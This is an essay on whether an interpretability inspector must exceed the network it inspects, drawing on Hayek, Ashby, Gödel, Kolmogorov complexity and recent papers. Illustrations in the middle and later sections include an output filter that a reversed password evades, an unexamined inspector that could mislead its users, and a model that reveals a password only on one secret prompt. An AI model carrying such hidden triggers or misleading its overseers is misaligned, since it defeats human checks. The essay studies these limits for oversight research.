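# Must an Inspector Be Larger Than the Neural Network It Inspects?

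## What does it mean to understand a network, and what makes an inspector larger?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers that no programmer chose. The largest networks have billions or even trillions of these numbers. Anyone with the file can read every number, but the people who build these systems mostly cannot explain why a network gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why networks give the answers they do.

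An old intuition holds that only something bigger or more complex than a system can fully understand it. If so, people have little hope of understanding the largest networks, and two networks of equal size can never fully understand each other. The intuition can be read as many different claims, because "understand" can mean at least five achievements and "bigger" can refer to at least three quantities. Some of these claims are plainly false, and others are true almost by definition. Here, the target is the network under inspection, and the inspector is whatever tries to understand it, whether a person, an ordinary program or another network.

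### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a network that works on text. It takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are its activations, which differ with every input and aren't needed once the output has been computed. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

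Nobody knows good weights in advance, so researchers find them by training the network. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, they start with random weights and have the network predict the next word of real text trillions of times. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can follow that code without much trouble. But what the network learns is stored in millions of weights, which nobody can follow.

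A target with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory card. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the target needs about 16 billion operations per token. Training takes more computation because each forward pass needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes corrections for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. With two operations forward and four backward, training takes six operations per weight per token, the rule that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³ operations.

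These are realistic figures. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a public Swiss model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and a larger version with 70 billion weights. Their detailed count of the operations for the larger version came to 6.74 × 10²⁴. The rule of six gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is about 7 per cent too low but close enough here.

### Five things that people call understanding

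The least demanding candidate for understanding a network is having a copy that runs. Anyone who downloads the 16 gigabytes has a complete description of the target, and can change any number in it and watch the effect. Few people would call this understanding. Lillicrap and Kording report that nobody they know feels such a description lets them grasp how the processing works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this gap between description and understanding as the strange paradox of the field. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the machinery that carries out the algorithm. A running copy gives the inspector the machinery, but the inspector still has to find the algorithm. Having a copy still belongs on the list because the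 crudest version of the size intuition, that a big thing will not fit inside a small one, is a claim about copies.

Understanding a network can also mean predicting its output on a given input. This is a single-input question, and an inspector that has a copy of the target can answer it by running the copy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a record of every operation in such a run amounts to a formal proof that the target gives this output on this input, but they consider it a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), traces the problem to the record treating every input independently, so a thousand such records would not show what the target's behavior on a thousand prompts has in common. An inspector that could predict the output with a tenth of the arithmetic would have a shortcut that the copy alone does not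 provide.

A question about all inputs can take far more computation to answer. Suppose the target has seen a password in training, and someone wants to know whether any prompt will make it output that password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. Running the target on all of them would take about 10⁶¹ operations, compared with 7 × 10²³ for all of its training. Testers therefore try a sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines behavioural interpretability as the study of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. If no prompt in the test set produces the password, an untested prompt still might.

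A question about a huge number of cases can still be answerable. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but Lillicrap and Kording note that a player with three rules can be unbeatable in all of them, so nobody has to list the games. They estimate that Go has around 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, even counting only the reasonably probable ones, and no such set of rules is known for it. Whether a question about all inputs can be answered with little computation depends on how much regularity there is to exploit, which the number of inputs alone does not measure.

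The three rules of tic-tac-toe are also a small example of what most researchers want, a short account of a network's mechanism. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, and of the operations on them, that produces a particular behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that, for a human reader, the account's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs.

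A description can be shorter than the original without explaining it, as a zip file is. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, make the same point with astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by copying it in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about planets. Kepler's laws differ from the shorthand because they predict positions that are not in the catalogue.

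They give the idea a standard formal shape. The cost of describing some data D with a model M is

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D|M) is the length of whatever remains to be written down once the model has done its predicting. For the string ABABAB the model is "repeat AB" and almost nothing remains. Applied to a target, the first term is the length of the account and the second is the list of cases in which the target departs from it. A neat story that is wrong about the network has a small first term and an enormous second one. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) builds on the same principle and proposes description length as a quantity for interpretability researchers to drive down.

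Prediction also gives a practical test of explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a passage, a question about it and a model's answer, then guesses the model's answer to a changed question about the same passage. It guesses once without an explanation of the original answer and once with one. If the second guess is better, the explanation carried some information about how the model behaves. This is a modest standard, since an explanation might help with a similar question and still get the mechanism wrong, but many explanations that sound good could fail it.

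Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat a maxim that nobody interprets a network as such, only a network at a given scale of precision. An account that is right 90 per cent of the time can be much shorter than one that is always right, so any claim about the size of an explanation should include an error rate. A short account may also not exist. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that it does for broadly capable systems, because so much of what such systems learn is peculiar fact, for example that balloons are rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view as a working conjecture, that people can understand the general algorithms a network learns, and they concede that the project is intractable without it. Both positions could be partly right, because a network could combine a compact set of procedures with a long and incompressible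 store of facts.

Verifying one stated property differs from the other kinds of understanding because the developer has already done the searching. The developer states that the target has some property and supplies evidence, which the inspector only has to check. Evidence that is easier to check than to find is called a certificate. Checking can succeed where every other kind of understanding fails. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, is a cryptographic technique that convinces a listener that a statement is true without revealing why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this against such proofs, arguing that "good explanations are compressions, not cryptography". That objection is fair for a scientist, but a regulator who only wants to know that the target will never give out the password may be satisfied with such a proof.

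### Three senses of size

Storage is the number of bits a system holds, and compute is the number of operations it performs. The two often rise together, but not always. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes "mixture of experts" networks, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few of them. Such a network can hold many times the weights of an ordinary one while performing roughly the same number of operations per token, so whether it is larger depends on whether size means storage or compute.

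Description length, the remaining sense, is the number of bits in the shortest full description of a thing. Its exact form is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x): the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x and then stops. Compare two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

11010001011011100100111101000101

The first string is "01" repeated sixteen times. The second looks like a record of 32 coin flips, and there is no evident way to describe it except to write it out. The difference is slight at this length, but if both strings continued in the same manner to a million digits, a one-line program could still print the first, while a program for the second would have to contain about a million digits. The second string's K would therefore be about as large as the string itself. Changing the programming language shifts these values only by a fixed amount, however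 long the string is.

Something simple can look random. The digits of pi do, but *Randomness* points out that a short program can generate them endlessly, so they contain only a few bits of information. K also ignores running time, and a very short program may run for a very long time. *Algorithmic Information Theory* mentions a variant by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time as a penalty.

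The example target has a K of at most about 128 billion bits (16 gigabytes), since a program can always just list the weights, and K may be far lower. An inspector also has a description length, which can be tiny. A program that tries every ten-token prompt on the target and checks the outputs for the password is only a few lines long and needs almost no storage beyond the copy of the target. Measured by compute, though, this inspector is too large for anyone ever to build, because it needs 10⁶¹ operations.

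### An inspector of the same size, with a disk

Now suppose the inspector is a second network with 8 billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes. The inspector can read the target from a disk, so it doesn't need spare room in its own weights to hold the target, contrary to the crude version of the intuition.

The inspector has to read the target in pieces, because the 8-billion-weight model of Hernández-Cano and colleagues accepts at most 65,536 tokens at a time. At one token per weight, the target's weights fill that window about 122,000 times. By the rule of two operations per weight, one complete reading takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is too low for inputs this long, because the rule leaves out attention, the step in which a network compares each token with the ones before it. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention starts to dominate at eight times the network's width, which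 is about 33,000 tokens for this model. At a full window, attention takes roughly twice as many operations as everything else. Including it triples the total to about 4 × 10²⁰, which is still only about one two-thousandth of the operations needed to train the target. Between windows, the inspector keeps only the notes it writes to the disk.

Reading every weight does not guarantee understanding any of them. As Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". But the exercise shows that "an inspector of the same size" is ambiguous unless we say whether the disk counts as part of the inspector. If it does, the inspector holds at least 32 gigabytes and is twice the size of the target. Anything that holds a copy of the target in addition to its own weights is then larger than the target, so the old intuition that an inspector must be larger is trivially true of copies.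 If the disk does not count, an inspector the same size as the target can easily hold a copy, and so can a much smaller system. It is not obvious where to draw the line, because a network in use always holds more than its weights. For a model with the Swiss model's dimensions, the activations that the inspector must keep while it works through a full window take up another 8 or 9 gigabytes.

Extra time also makes "larger" ambiguous. An inspector that does the same work per token as its target may use a million times as much compute in total, if it spends a million tokens thinking about one token of the target's output. Anyone who claims that an inspector must be larger therefore has to specify which resource they mean, whether outside storage and extra time count, and what kind of understanding they have in mind.

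| Kind of understanding | Sense of size it might tax | In the 8-billion-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a copy that runs | Storage | 16 gigabytes, in memory or on a disk |
| Predicting the output on a given input | Compute | 16 billion operations per token, unless there is a shortcut |
| Answering a question about all inputs | Compute | 10⁶¹ operations for ten-token prompts, if the inspector must try each one |
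| Giving a short account of the mechanism | Description length, plus compute for the search | Well under 128 billion bits, if a short account exists |
| Verifying one stated property | Compute for the check, storage for the certificate | One forward pass per token for a claim about one input; otherwise it depends on the certificate |

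## Why have people thought that nothing can understand its equal?

The size intuition is most familiar from the joke that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who attributed it to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to around 1938. O'Toole found nothing earlier in print, so the date depends on the son's memory. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist and notes that the biologist Lyall Watson is often credited instead. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* credits a different Emerson Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929, who would have been about nine in 1938.

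The joke assumes, without argument, that a brain's ability to understand always lags behind its complexity. Mice do not understand mouse brains, but ability might grow faster than complexity and overtake it in brains more complex than a mouse's, or more complex than ours. Ruling out understanding between equals requires a reason why this can't happen. The joke is also about one brain understanding itself, while in practice thousands of neuroscientists share the work and write down what they learn.

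### Hayek's argument from classification

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the most careful attempt to explain why nothing could understand its equal. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he treated the mind as a network of nerve connections that sorts signals into classes and keeps changing with experience. Smith (1997), in *The Connectionist Mind*, reads the book as a forerunner of research on artificial neural networks, so Hayek's argument applies to them more naturally than most philosophy of its time does.

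Hayek held that explaining an event means building a model of it in the brain, and that building a model is a kind of classification, so his proof starts with machines that classify. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the machine sorts it, and the machine's complexity by the number of classes it must tell apart. If objects have 20 yes-or-no properties, such as being red or being heavy, each object has a complexity of 20. The machine must respond differently to each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of properties, so by these measures it is far more complex than anything it sorts. Hayek concluded that an agent can explain only things less complex than itself, and that the human brain can therefore never fully explain its own operations. In his view, a more complex brain might explain ours, but no brain could fully explain itself. The philosophers Karl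 Popper and Michael Scriven approached a similar conclusion by asking whether a predictor can foresee its own behaviour or an equal's.

Hayek's proof depends on measuring the object one way and the machine another. A row of 20 switches can record any object with 20 yes-or-no properties, because the switches can be set in 1,048,576 different ways. If we measure both in bits, the object's description takes 20 bits, and the machine needs only 20 bits of storage to record it.

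His illustrations have the same weakness. One is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must respond to many lengths although each object has only one. By that standard, a metre rule marked in millimetres is more complex than a wristwatch. Another illustration is a calculator whose display stops at 999,999,999. Hayek correctly pointed out that it can perform many more calculations than it can count. Counting only additions of two different numbers, there are already 2.5 × 10¹⁷. But that figure has 18 digits, so two such displays side by side could show it.

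Hayek could have repaired the argument by making the object a classifier too. Suppose the target outputs yes or no for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. An inspector able to record any conceivable target of this kind would need 1,048,576 bits, one for each answer. But an actual inspector faces one particular target. If that target outputs yes for whatever is red and heavy, and no for everything else, one short sentence describes all its answers. The repaired argument shows that no small inspector can handle every conceivable target, but it doesn't settle whether a small inspector can explain the targets that people actually build.

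Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego Część II*, a Polish paper on the limits of scientific explanation, is more sympathetic to Hayek. Gorazda accepts the argument if a full explanation means a model one can extend to any level of detail, but objects that it rests on "very strong assumptions", including that the mind is a computing device that classifies and that an explanation has to be complete. Scientists hardly ever demand complete explanations. Explanations come in degrees, and a better one answers more questions.

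Hayek called an incomplete explanation an "explanation of the principle". It shows how things of a certain type work without predicting what a particular one will do. For example, physicists may know exactly how waves form and still be unable to predict the shape of the next wave at a given spot in the ocean. Hayek thought this kind of explanation differed from detailed explanation only in degree, and he believed that we could explain the mind in principle but never in detail.

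*A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's "Epistemic Turn"* (Scheall, 2014) sets out Hayek's view that a full explanation needs both a theory and the particular facts to put into it. Physicists cannot fully explain a wave because they lack the facts to put into their theory. An inspector already has every fact about a neural network, down to the last weight, but has no theory for working out which of them matter.

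Hayek also denied that anyone could explain a mind one piece at a time, because he thought each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others. Experiments can test whether the parts of an artificial network depend on each other this much.

Hayek allowed one large exception, however, because the limit applies only while the brain itself does the classifying. Someone who knows the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduces the brain and predicts what it will do. Hayek saw no contradiction in this and compared it to building a calculator that solves problems nobody has solved before. The exception covers most of interpretability, since people inspect neural networks almost entirely using machines.

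### Must a controller contain a model?

Hayek borrowed the idea of negative feedback from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as Oliva (2015) documents in *The Road to Servomechanisms*. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, asked how much a controller needs to keep a system steady. He answered with the law of requisite variety, in which variety is the number of different states something can take. As *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) states it, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of the regulator. If a system faces 12 kinds of disturbance and its regulator has 3 responses, there will be at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. To hold the outcome perfectly steady, the regulator needs 12 responses. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System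 Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's summary that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety".

The law requires the regulator to match the disturbances rather than the target's size, so it supports the size intuition less than it may seem to. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) warns that the law depends on how one counts the disturbances. Two that call for the same response should count as one. Suppose the goal is to stop the 8-billion-weight target from revealing its password. There are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, but a filter on the output needs only two responses, passing the text on or blocking it, and a few lines of code can search the text for the password. This filter would miss the password spelled backwards, so a stricter goal would take a more elaborate filter. How elaborate depends on the distinctions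 that the goal requires, not on the number of weights in the target. The filter can also do its job without providing any explanation of the target.

Ashby's best-known result goes further, at least in its title. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system with possible states S, a regulator with possible actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy,

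H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They then prove that the simplest of the best regulators follows a mapping from S to R, which means that it has one fixed action for each state of the system.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then lower the entropy by choosing one action a little more often and the other a little less, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the outcomes more uneven. But then it was not the best regulator. So in any state, all the actions that the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy.

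This is much less than the title promises. Conant and Ashby write in their abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, a word that normally means a one-to-one match of structure. But they prove only that the regulator has one action for each state of the system, and many states can share an action. A thermostat switches the heating on at 15, 16 and 17 degrees, so nobody could work out the temperature from what it does. It still meets the theorem's definition of a model, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in this sense. A computer's power switch left off would meet the definition too. Its single action always results in no output, whichever network is on the computer, so the switch counts as a perfect regulator and a model of every one of those networks.

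Specialists have made similar complaints. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism that the theorem's definitions are loose and that its proof does not clearly establish its main claim. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem does not cover every good regulator, because Conant and Ashby set aside those that are "unnecessarily complex". They also explain that a model, in Conant and Ashby's 1970 sense, is roughly a coarse-grained version of what it models.

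Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that does cover every good regulator. They start from a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. If a device can keep the room in that range indefinitely from some starting point, an observer can always interpret the device as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals come in. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model of anything.

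A controller has to distinguish two states of its target only when they require different actions. Its most demanding task would be to reproduce the target's output on every input. Every difference in output would then matter, so the controller would need as many responses as the target has outputs. Even then, it would only have to match the target's variety, not exceed it.

### Von Neumann on building and describing

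The mathematician John von Neumann suggested a different obstacle in lectures in the late 1940s. It is easier to describe what a simple thing does than to build it, but he thought that past some level of complexity, building it becomes easier than describing it. His example was the ability to recognise a triangle whatever its size and however crookedly it is drawn. A full account of this ability might never end, and he thought the simplest complete description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

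Neural networks fit this suggestion well, since the code that trains a network is far easier to follow than what the network learns. However, von Neumann's remark combines two difficulties, and neither requires a larger inspector. The first is that a network may have no description shorter than itself, but an inspector can still store the whole network on a disk. The second is that it is hard to say what a complex object will do. This is mostly a matter of compute, and an inspector that had to try every possible prompt would have just as many to try if it were larger. Von Neumann offered no theorem relating the complexity of a prover or predictor to that of its subject, though Gregory Chaitin and Shane Legg later proved such theorems.

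### Gödel and the endless chain of explainers

Hayek called the idea of a mind explaining itself a logical contradiction. He later described Gödel's theorem as "but a special case" of his own principle, in work that Gorazda quotes. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the same connection for large language models (LLMs).

Cheng's main argument works by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, they would have a set of readable rules covering everything it does. Such a set would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can capture all that a language model does. But the history of expert systems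 only shows that the rules people wrote by hand were weak. Rules extracted from a working network could be far more numerous and far better. In a sense, the weights and the arithmetic of the forward pass are already an exact set of rules. Nobody can take in all 8 billion weights, so an explanation people could understand would need a much shorter set, and expert systems provide little evidence on whether one would be enough.

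Cheng then argues that a language model could not explain itself because, by Gödel's theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. But the theorems Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 limit what a system can prove, not what it can describe. He showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements and cannot prove its own consistency. His method even relies on self-description. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about numbers could also be read as statements about the system.

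Programs can describe themselves completely as well. Here is one in the programming language Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

Its output is the same 31 characters. The text between the quotation marks is a template with a gap at %r. The final command prints the template, filling the gap with the template's own text, quotation marks included. (The doubled percent sign prints as a single one.) Because the program uses one piece of text twice, as the pattern to print and as the material that fills the pattern, it doesn't need to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on for ever. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, shows that a programmer can rewrite any program so that it has its own full text to work on. An AI system with a disk can more simply open the file that holds its weights.

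A full self-description is only a copy, which is the least demanding kind of understanding. Gödel's theorem does show that a system cannot settle some questions about itself, most famously whether it is consistent. Adding a one-line axiom is enough to settle that question about the old system, while size does not help. A system that has all the old axioms plus "the old system is consistent" can immediately prove the old system's consistency, though it still cannot prove its own.

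Cheng also rejects collaboration between people and language models, arguing that two systems that cannot explain themselves do not overcome this limitation by working together. This overlooks the possibility that each could explain the other, just as two barbers who cannot cut the hair on the backs of their own heads can cut each other's. Cheng would be right about proofs of consistency, because two consistent systems of the kind Gödel studied cannot each prove the other's consistency. But an explanation of how a network reaches its answers is not a consistency proof, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent two networks from explaining each other in this way.

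That leaves explanation by a larger system. Cheng objects that someone would then have to explain the larger system, then whatever explained that, and so on without end. Hayek's "and so on" describes the same regress. If every explainer must be larger than what it explains, some explainer will always go unexplained, but this doesn't show that explainers must be larger. Cheng's objection even leaves open that the larger system could explain the smaller one. A cardiologist can explain a heart although nobody has explained the cardiologist's brain. And if smaller inspectors turned out to be good enough, the chain would run downwards and end. If each inspector were half the size of what it inspects, a chain that began at 8 billion weights would reach a single weight after 33 steps.

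The regress does raise a problem of trust, because an inspector that nobody has examined could be mistaken about the target or mislead the people who rely on it. But people can test its findings without first explaining how the inspector works. If it identifies a block of weights as storing the password, they can set those weights to zero and see whether the target still produces the password.

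## Must a complete description of a network be as large as the network?

Von Neumann suspected that some objects have no description shorter than themselves. He was right, and a counting argument proves it. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 programs shorter than 10 bits, since a program is also a string of bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 20-bit strings has a description less than half its length.

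The same counting argument works for strings of any length. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, points out that there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits. Because "there aren't enough short programs to go around" (Baez 2016, *Surprises in Logic*), the share of n-bit strings that a program can shorten by more than k bits is below 2⁻ᵏ.

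The example target has 8 billion weights, stored in a file of 128 billion bits. Among all possible files of that size, fewer than one in 2¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ has a description even 1 per cent shorter. But this counting argument does not show whether any particular file can be shortened, and training does not set weights at random. Trained networks can be far from typical. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes some language models in close to one bit per weight, while the target's file uses 16.

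An inspector is concerned with the function f that takes each input to the target's output, rather than with the file of weights. The complexity of f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the output on every input. K(f) is at most the complexity of the file plus the length of a program that runs networks, and it may be far smaller. For example, suppose someone sets the last layer's weights to zero and chooses all the others by coin flips. The file has no short description, but its behaviour does, because the network gives every token the same probability whatever the prompt.

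### Explanations simpler than the network

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function g that approximates f, and measures its simplicity by K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g. The central theorem is that if g is simpler than f by more than a constant, the two differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, but it would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

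This is true of every target and every inspector, but it does little more than restate the definition of K(f). We cannot infer from it how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how badly. Suppose a target outputs its password only in reply to one ten-token prompt that its developer chose at random. Specifying one prompt among 10⁵⁰ takes about 166 bits, so an explanation that leaves out the exception is about 166 bits shorter than an exact one, and it is wrong about a single prompt. If the secret prompt were 60,000 random tokens long, leaving it out would shorten the explanation by about a million bits, and the explanation would still be wrong about a single prompt. That error is negligible for most purposes, but a regulator worried about the password cares only about that prompt.

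Rao concludes that no regulator can have AI of unrestricted capability, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. The theorem supports this only if a single wrong answer, to any prompt, counts as more than negligible error. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as K(f) rises further above what people can grasp, but the bound behind that argument is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which stays the same however complex the network becomes. Cheng cites the theorem as proof of a trade-off, and claims to go further by showing that the valuable part of a language model is exactly the part nobody can explain. Nothing in Rao's proof supports this, since the input on which a short explanation fails could be gibberish.

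Some functions have no accurate short explanation. If coin flips decided every answer of the earlier target, which answers yes or no for each of 1,048,576 combinations of properties, any given explanation would be right about half the time. By a standard bound on coin flips, which Rao uses, its chance of being right on at least three quarters of the combinations is below one in 2¹⁸⁹⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ explanations of up to 100,000 bits, so almost certainly every one of them gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Rao overstates the result by extending it to explanations almost as long as the whole table, since the counting argument works only up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. But a table of coin flips contains nothing to understand, and a trained network with no more pattern than that would be useless on any question outside its training data.

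Another of Rao's bounds is false. It implies that an explanation can carry no more information from its input to its output than K(g), the length of its program. The function that returns its input unchanged is a counterexample. Its program is a few characters long, but given a million random bits, it returns all of them. The proof assumes that a short program can have only a small range of possible outputs, but this program has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs for inputs of that length. If the bound held, a small program could not copy a large target's weights from one disk to another.

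### Explaining one answer at a time

An explanation can be much shorter if it only covers inputs close to a given one. Rao shows this for smooth functions, whose output changes by at most some amount L for each unit that the input moves. If L is 2 and the explanation may be off by 0.1, a single number is enough for all inputs within 0.05 of the given one, because the output cannot change by more than 0.1 over that distance. To cover every input between 0 and 1, Rao divides the range into small boxes and stores one number for each. A function of one variable needs only ten boxes, but a function of ten variables needs 32 along each side, or about 10¹⁵ in all.

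That recipe works for any smooth function, but many smooth functions need far less. The average of ten numbers is a smooth function of ten variables, and one line of code computes it exactly. Rao also claims that local explanations stay short as the region around the input grows, because a program can work out which box an input falls into and return the number for that box. But the program has to store or compute those numbers, so a larger region may need a longer explanation. The result holds for regions small enough that one number is sufficient.

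For a language model, the smallest region is a single prompt. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies even there. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the target gives the correct answer y to the prompt x. Anyone who has an exact explanation of how the target responds to x can pick out y with about −log Q(y|x) further bits. The explanation and those extra bits together describe y, so, ignoring small terms,

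length of the explanation − log Q(y|x) ≥ length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, none of which are in a prompt that asks for it by the owner's name. If the target always gives the right number, Q(y|x) is 1, its logarithm is zero, and an exact explanation of the answer has to include the 33 bits.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment, an AI system that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. Their inequality is too weak to show this for text answers. A program can always produce an answer by printing a stored copy of it, so the right-hand side of the inequality is never much more than the length of the answer. For a one-page reply, the inequality requires at most about a page of explanation, which is short enough for anyone to read.

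The counting argument gives a stronger result for the target as a whole. If the target can recite a million random phone numbers, an exact account of its behaviour almost certainly has to contain about 33 million bits. Facts of this kind made Lillicrap and Kording doubt that short accounts of capable networks exist. Still, 33 million bits is less than a thousandth of the size of the target's file.

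### An inspector for every possible target

So far the inspector has had one target to describe, but Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complex a system must be to handle every target up to a given complexity. His predictors read a sequence one bit at a time and guess the next bit. A predictor has learned a sequence once it permanently stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, storage and data, so only the length of its program limits what it can learn.

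A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that outputs a million coin flips followed by endless zeros needs about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the flips end. So an inspector can predict a target far more complex than itself if all the complexity is in a part where mistakes are acceptable.

However, for every predictor there is a sequence that it never learns. A generator can build one by running the predictor, writing the opposite of each guess, and feeding that bit back to the predictor. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last bit will repeat. The sequence begins with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 and the next bit is 0. Continuing this way produces 101010 and so on, a simple alternating pattern. The program that generates such a sequence is the predictor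 plus a few lines that reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Adding chance to the guesses does not help, because the generator can always write the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

Suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it cannot be one of these, so its complexity is greater than n. But the complexity of that sequence is at most the predictor's complexity plus a constant. The predictor's complexity must therefore be at least n minus the constant. Even with unlimited resources, no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

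A universal predictor must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it handles, and Legg also proves that it need not be noticeably more complex. The predictor in his proof runs every program of up to n bits side by side and follows one that matches the sequence so far. To determine when to stop waiting for more programs to catch up, it needs the number of programs that go on printing forever. Nobody has a general way to compute that number, but writing it down takes only about n bits, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where it ends. For n = 128 billion, the surplus over n is about 75 bits plus a constant.

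These predictors are at a disadvantage compared with someone inspecting a neural network, because they receive only outputs. An inspector that has the target's file can run the target, and the program for doing so is just as short for a complicated target as for a simple one. The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. The example target spends about 16 billion operations on a token, and 2ⁿ exceeds the number of steps needed well before the hundredth bit. If the target always chose its most probable token and wrote forever, the short predictor would eventually learn to predict the text. But nobody could run that predictor, because it tries every program no longer than the text so far. If the target has no description shorter than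 its file, the predictor would have to try about 2¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs.

### Proving that no shorter description exists

Suppose an inspector has written an exact account of the target in 10 billion bits and wants to know whether a shorter one exists. It could run every shorter program and look for one that matches the target. But some of those programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones.

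Chaitin proved that mathematical reasoning cannot settle the matter either. A mathematical theory starts from axioms, and a computer can list every proof that follows from them, shortest first. Suppose a program searches this list for a proof that some particular string has complexity greater than a billion bits, and prints the string if it finds one. The program is short because it needs only the axioms, the rules for checking proofs, and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits. If it found such a proof and the proof were correct, this short program would print a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is impossible. A theory that proves only true statements therefore contains no such proof for any string, even though almost all long strings are that complex.

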